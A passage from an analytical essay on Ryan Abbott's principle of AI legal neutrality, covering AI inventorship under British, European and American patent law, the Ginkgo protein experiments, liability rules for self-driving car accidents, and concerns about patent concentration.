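The English and European rulings also give applicants a reason to hide an AI's role. Counsel for the British patent office told the Supreme Court that if Thaler had named himself at the start, "there would have been no objection". Tappin agreed that an applicant who hid the AI's role would have had no trouble, and suggested that lawmakers might consider requiring disclosure. IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) describes Thaler as a victim of his own honesty. That is a little generous, since he wanted a test case and needed the disclosure to get one. But a company with no cause to promote would learn from these cases to leave the AI out of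 its applications, which is the practice Abbott set out to change.

Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, note that most countries do not require applicants to say how an invention was made. Patent offices generally accept the names on the form and rely on anyone left out to complain about false credit, which an AI cannot do. A competitor could challenge the patent later, but only if it found out how the invention was made.

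### The American test and the Ginkgo experiments

The United States takes a different approach from Germany. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, issued on 28 November 2025, describes AI systems as tools comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases, even though they may "generate ideas". When one person works with an AI, examiners ask only whether that person conceived the invention. Conception requires "a specific, settled idea", and a general goal or research plan is not enough.

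The notice replaced guidance from February 2024, which had used a test for joint inventors to assess whether the human's contribution was significant. IPKat (2024) reported that, under the earlier guidance, merely owning or overseeing an AI did not make someone an inventor. The USPTO now says that test applies only between humans. Rich and Borella (2025) consider this a change of emphasis by a new administration, since the case law is the same. A law firm writing on Mondaq thinks the new approach arguably makes human inventorship easier to establish, for example for a team member who interprets ambiguous AI results and chooses what to pursue.

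The guidance does not cover the case where the AI supplies the complete idea and a person merely reads it. If understanding the output counts as conception, almost any competent user could be the inventor. If it does not, the invention has no inventor and nobody can patent it, which is the gap Abbott describes. Applicants who truthfully name an AI as the sole inventor in a foreign application can also be at a disadvantage, because a later American application cannot claim that application's filing date.

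A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks shows how hard the test can be to apply. In February 2026, the companies reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory in Boston, had designed and run more than 36,000 protein synthesis experiments over six months. The resulting recipe cost 40% less than the previous benchmark. According to R&D World, nobody filed for a patent.

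A change of reagent was central to the saving, and GPT-5 proposed it before it had access to the internet or to the preprint in which Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford described the benchmark. Ginkgo's staff had the goal of making protein more cheaply, but if they learned of the change from GPT-5, it is hard to say that they conceived it. GPT-5 did, in Abbott's functional sense. A patent claim to that change alone would probably have failed for lack of novelty whoever the inventor was, because Jewett's group had independently made the same change and published its work.

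Now suppose Ginkgo had claimed the whole recipe. Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty said people improved the reagents, decided when to show the model the preprint, and made judgements that it could not. Improving the reagents might count towards conception if the claim covered them, but deciding when to share a document looks more like supervision. Jewett called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own, so some of the credit may belong to his laboratory, and the similarity could also make the recipe obvious. Ginkgo's staff would probably qualify as inventors fairly easily under the German standard, but lawyers would have to go through the claim feature by feature under the American one.

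Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that this sorting is often impossible because human and machine contributions become too entangled to separate. They would name the person who directed the work and put the invention into practice, even where the AI supplied the main insight. The Ginkgo case suggests that the contributions can sometimes be separated, since GPT-5 suggested the reagent change before it saw the preprint. This makes good records more important. Kim and Block (2026), in *The Hidden Trap in AI Innovation*, warn companies that the real risk is being unable to prove what the human invented. But a complete record could also prove that no human conceived the key idea. Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, the invention would still be patentable in that case, but with the inaccurate credit that Abbott objects to.

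### Abbott's argument without DABUS

There is now better evidence than DABUS that a machine can produce a complete and valuable idea. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro contributed to disproving Erdős Problem #397, a conjecture that had stood for decades, as R&D World reports. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a certain kind of logical formula. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving this problem must take exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the same hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. These results don't settle whether such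 ideas are patentable, and patent law generally excludes abstract mathematics, but they make it hard to maintain that AI can only carry out ideas that people already had.

Evidence from industry is closer to Abbott's subject, though less clear-cut. According to IPWatchdog, a representative of the drug company Novartis told a USPTO meeting that its molecule-design system, JAEGER, generated intellectual property with very little contribution from the human inventors. R&D World lists several other discoveries made with AI, including antibody fragments and a battery material, but notes that humans set the objective and judged the results in each case. Abbott would not treat setting a familiar objective as inventing, but judging the results might qualify if it took enough skill.

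Without DABUS, Abbott loses his most prominent example and any claim that the courts confirmed it. He can still argue that if an AI does the work of conception and no person does, a law that requires human conception must either refuse the patent or credit someone who did not conceive the invention. That argument is more pressing now than when he filed the DABUS applications. How often the situation arises is still unknown, partly because applicants have so little reason to report it.

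## Is treating people and AI alike a sound rule, and who would gain from it?

Neutrality is useful for spotting laws that favour people or machines by accident. It is less useful for deciding what should replace them, because someone must first judge whether a machine and a person are doing the same thing, and Abbott's critics often doubt that they are. Under his proposals, some accident victims would lose compensation they can claim today, and the owners of the best AI systems could patent inventions that nobody can patent now.

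### The charge of false equivalence

The Hebrew University of Jerusalem held an online symposium on *The Reasonable Robot* in May 2021, and the *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies* published three commentaries on the book in 2022. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote *The Interesting Robot*, and the Israeli scholars Omri Rachum-Twaig and Ohad Somech wrote *The Law of AI*. Carys Craig, who also denies that machines can be authors, wrote the third.

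Craig (2022), in *The Relational Robot*, calls neutrality an interesting idea but a potentially dangerous default. She argues that Abbott compares one machine with one person, reasons by analogy between them, and so treats unlike things as equivalent. She would begin with the purpose of each area of law and ask what relationships between people a rule would create. The law should treat people and machines differently if its purpose calls for that. Craig also calls her approach technological neutrality, meaning that the law should pursue its aims consistently, whatever the technology.

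Surveillance illustrates her point. A police officer may stand on a corner and watch who walks past. A network of cameras with face recognition does this on every corner at once and keeps a record. A rule that treated the two alike because both are "watching" would permit surveillance that no police force could have carried out with officers alone.

Abbott answered all three commentaries in *Rational Robots* (2022). His book had already dealt with much of this criticism. In its closing chapter, *Alternative Perspectives on AI Legal Neutrality* (2020), he argues that the principle is coherent even though it permits different rules for AI and people in some cases and at times conflicts with other regulatory aims. In the introduction, he writes that neutrality should not reduce transparency or accountability.

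This reply makes the principle easier to defend but also weaker. If lawmakers may depart from neutrality whenever a law's purpose gives them good reason, then they decide the hard cases by that purpose, as Craig says they should. Neutrality still has some value, because it requires anyone who wants different rules for people and machines to explain why. As Abbott notes, nobody designed American tax law to favour software over workers. Lawmakers would have noticed this effect sooner if they had routinely asked why the two were taxed differently.

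Neutrality also leaves open many of the problems that regulators face, such as who owns personal data and when people have a right to an explanation of an AI's decision, both of which Abbott mentions in his introduction. Its foundation is open to dispute too. Abbott distinguishes neutrality from the moral principle behind anti-discrimination law, and defends it on the ground that it would benefit human well-being. But judging laws by their total effect on well-being is utilitarian, and utilitarianism is itself a moral position that many people reject. Abbott could accept this without giving up the principle, but the objection matters for his proposals on accidents, which depend on adding up deaths.

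Simon Chesterman (2021), dean of law at the National University of Singapore, called the book "accessible and illuminating" in a review quoted by the book's publisher, Cambridge University Press. The lawyer Christian Mammen reviewed it for Practice Source. According to the site's summary of his *Book Review*, he thought that neutrality might be problematic but that lawyers should heed Abbott's call to rethink the law around AI.

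### One collision under four rules

Suppose a car hits a child who runs into the road at night. The table shows how her family's claim would go under current American law and under the changes Abbott (2018) proposed in *The Reasonable Computer*. The table simplifies product liability law, as he does.

| Driver and rule | What the family must prove | Who pays if they succeed | What the rule encourages |
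|---|---|---|---|
| Person, negligence (now) | A reasonable driver would have avoided her | The driver, usually through an insurer | Careful driving |
| AI, strict liability (now) | The car was defective and the defect caused the injury | The manufacturer or retailer, however careful it was | Safer products, though automation costs more |
| AI, negligence (Abbott's proposal) | A reasonable person would have avoided her | The manufacturer or retailer | Replacing human drivers with safer AI |
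| Person, AI standard (Abbott's later stage) | A self-driving car would have avoided her | The driver, usually through an insurer | Letting the AI drive |

The third rule applies only if the supplier first proves that its AI is probably safer on average than a human driver. Otherwise strict liability remains.

Now suppose it was too dark for any human driver to see the child in time. The car's sensors detected her, but a software error kept the car from responding. The family would get nothing from a human driver, who could not have stopped. Under strict liability, they could recover from the supplier because the software was defective. Under Abbott's proposal, they would get nothing if the supplier had shown that its AI was safer on average, since a reasonable person would have hit her too. The main drawback of equal treatment is that it can leave victims uncompensated in cases like this.

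In daylight, the family might do better under Abbott's proposal than they do now. If an attentive driver would have stopped, the family would only have to show how the car behaved, not find the fault in its software. In the chapter *Reasonable Robots* (2020), Abbott argues that a test based on the AI's activity would be simpler to administer than one based on its design. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and AI agents, expects developers to claim that they could not have foreseen a harm because its cause was novel or obscure. Abbott's test would remove that excuse, because the court would compare the car's conduct with a person's and would not need to ask what the developer foresaw.

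Strict liability for AI is also closer to negligence than the word "strict" suggests. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. That test is close to negligence, although it applies to the manufacturer's design rather than the car's behaviour at the time of the accident.

The objection that Abbott would blur responsibility is therefore only partly right. The AI never pays, and the victim's family knows whom to sue. When a person and an AI share the driving and both are at fault, he would apply the ordinary rule of joint and several liability, which generally lets the victim recover the full amount from either party. His proposal would, however, change how often the supplier has to pay.

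Abbott's safety test could be hard to apply. He admits that suppliers would have an incentive to exaggerate how safe their products are, and he relies on victims' lawyers to challenge them. If Tesla predicted one death for every 200 million miles but its cars caused one every 50 million, strict liability would return. He rejects a more lenient version that would accept a manufacturer's honest belief in its product, because that would "put foxes in charge of guarding henhouses". But the supplier holds most of the data, and a family suing over one accident may not be able to afford experts to analyse it. Software updates also make the test harder to apply, because the crash record of last year's version may not show how safe this year's is.

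An AI that is safer on average can also put some groups at greater risk. Abbott imagines a self-driving car that has fewer collisions overall but more with white cars, and he would still apply negligence when it hits one. This is much harder to accept if the group at greater risk is wheelchair users rather than white cars, even though they could still recover damages whenever a careful human driver would have avoided hitting them. Craig's advice to look at the relationships a rule creates is useful here, because comparing one AI with one driver would miss the problem.

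### Does strict liability keep safer cars off the road?

Abbott accepts these drawbacks because more people would live. He imagines a human driver and an AI driver that each travel ten billion miles. The human causes one death every 100 million miles and the AI one every billion, for a total of 110 deaths. Making the AI ten times safer would reduce the total only to 101, while replacing the human with a second copy of the original AI would reduce it to 20. He concludes that once AI is safer than people, the law should promote faster adoption even if this weakens the incentive to perfect the AI.

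The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if strict liability delays adoption significantly. Driverless taxis began carrying the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020 without the change in liability that Abbott wanted, though progress might have been somewhat faster under a different rule. Abbott cites research by the economist Amy Finkelstein as evidence that liability affects innovation: vaccine development increased after the United States set up a compensation fund that protected manufacturers from lawsuits. But that fund also pays people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault, so the example supports spreading the cost of accidents at least as well as it supports leaving part of that cost with the victims.

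Abbott's own figures also suggest that strict liability would do little to deter the use of AI when the safety gain is large. In his example, the human driver causes 100 deaths and the AI causes ten over the same distance. If half of the deaths caused by the human driver led to successful negligence claims, there would be 50 payments, compared with ten if the AI's supplier paid for every death. The supplier would add that cost to the price of the car, but the owner would no longer need to insure against their own bad driving. Strict liability is more likely to discourage the use of an AI that is only slightly safer than a person, but using that AI would also save fewer lives.

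Other scholars disagree about whether machines call for a new rule at all. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that drastic proposals to overturn conventional liability are ahistorical and unnecessary to protect victims. He would make it easier for courts to decide who was at fault, and his title adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets courts infer carelessness from the accident itself. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, takes the opposite view. It argues that when a task requires care for others, people who hand it to a machine that cannot perceive or act like a human have failed those others, even if the decision was reasonable, and should compensate anyone the machine injures. Abbott would object that this penalises a choice that saves lives. But a company can make the right choice and still pay the people it injures, provided that the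 payments do not stop it from making that choice, and the evidence so far suggests they probably would not.

Abbott thinks the more important part of his proposal is the later stage, in which courts judge human drivers by what an AI would have done. He would still let people drive, but at their own financial risk, and eventually they would be liable for nearly every accident they caused. By then courts would compare each AI with other AIs, so suppliers would no longer benefit from being compared with a person. The change would reduce accidents and compensate more victims, but it would be hard on people who cannot afford a self-driving car or live where none operates. Abbott partly allows for this by applying the standard only once automation is practicable, but a court would have to decide whether it must be practicable for most drivers or for the one being sued.

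Abbott is more cautious about punishing the AI itself. A legal person need not have the rights of a human being, and he argues in *AI Legal Neutrality*, an extract from the book, that an AI could in principle have obligations and no rights. That makes a criminal conviction conceivable, but he does not recommend it. Besides the legal upheaval, he worries that punishment would encourage people to think of AI as human. They might then trust it too much, or feel anxious about their own standing in society.

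### Patents and corporate power

If a few companies own the best inventing systems, they could accumulate most of the patents on those systems' inventions. Abbott intends the owners to be rewarded, and told the Senate subcommittee that naming the AI as inventor would allow rewards "to flow directly to the owners of inventive AI systems". This default matters most to a small laboratory that rents its AI, because the system's owner would also own the invention unless the contract gave the laboratory the rights. Abbott expects the parties to bargain for a better arrangement where they need one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assigned rights in their models' output to customers. But a dominant supplier with a uniquely good system might offer less generous terms.

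Countries could gain or lose too. Abbott recommended patent protection partly because the United States was likely to be a net exporter of AI-generated inventions, and he wanted the country to be able to demand that others respect its companies' rights. Countries that mainly import such inventions would pay more for them while the patents last.

Abbott answers the worry about concentration by saying that society would still get the inventions and that patents expire. In JURIST's *A Review of "The Reasonable Robot"* (2020), he also says he expects patents on AI output to bring more investment in inventive machines. If a drug would not otherwise exist, an expensive one is better than none, and cheaper copies can follow. But a patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, which is too long for a patient who needs the drug now. It also blocks competitors who reach the same invention independently,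 and such independent invention will become more common as more laboratories use similar AI. In those cases the public would have had the invention anyway, and the patent only raises its price.

His proposal to raise the standard for inventive step addresses that problem. He would raise it field by field, or even for one kind of problem at a time. He expects an inventive AI to replace the skilled person first in areas such as finding new uses for existing drugs, where AI can search large data sets for patterns. Applicants would have to disclose when an AI had contributed to conception, and the patent office would use those disclosures to track how far each field had changed. He warned the senators that without the higher standard, average workers would routinely patent their output. He quotes the Supreme Court, which said in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) that patents on advances that would have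 happened anyway hold back progress.

The patent law blog Written Description (2018) agreed that the standard should change as computers make inventing cheaper, but doubted that redefining the skilled person would achieve much, because that person's exact level of skill decides few cases. In later testimony, Abbott suggested that examiners could ask whether a standard AI can reproduce the invention with sufficient ease. This more concrete test would replace some guesswork with an experiment. The AI must not have been given the application or any later publication that describes the invention, so the patent office would have to keep older models or control what information newer ones could access. It would also have to decide how much help to put in the prompt, because stating the problem well may be most of the invention.

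Even a test that worked perfectly would not prevent patent ownership from becoming concentrated. Abbott's benchmark is the AI that researchers in a field commonly use, so a company with a better private system could routinely pass while everyone else failed. He told the senators that, under the higher standard, he expected patents to depend on an unusual insight, a more capable AI or, "perhaps most likely", specialised data that is not public. Large companies are more likely than small ones to have such AI and data. The proposal would reduce the number of patents on routine work, which would help small competitors, but the remaining patents could belong to fewer owners. Lawmakers would need other tools to address that, such as competition law or compulsory licences, which let others use a patented invention for a fee.

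Whether these companies need the patents depends on what the patents are meant to pay for. Developing a powerful AI is expensive, but a general-purpose system can earn money from subscriptions, and its owner can patent parts of the system itself. Once the system exists, each further invention may cost little. OpenAI and Ginkgo reported their protein recipe without anyone filing for a patent, perhaps because the publicity was valuable enough. Siemens had more to lose without a patent, since competitors could copy its component as soon as it went on sale. The case for a patent is stronger where copying is easy and the inventor has no other way to recover its costs.

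Abbott accepts that the need for incentives will shrink. He told the senators that there will also be less reason to reward the disclosure of secrets once others can easily work them out. He had foreseen the end of patents in their present form in *Everything Is Obvious*, and in 2023 he thought it was probably a long way off. But AI systems have since solved problems that experts had been unable to solve for decades, and the end may come much sooner in some fields than in others.

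Clinical trials will still cost money, which Abbott suggests covering with a period of exclusivity tied to the regulator's approval of the drug. This would reward the company that paid for the trials, whoever owned the AI, without anyone having to decide who or what had invented the drug.
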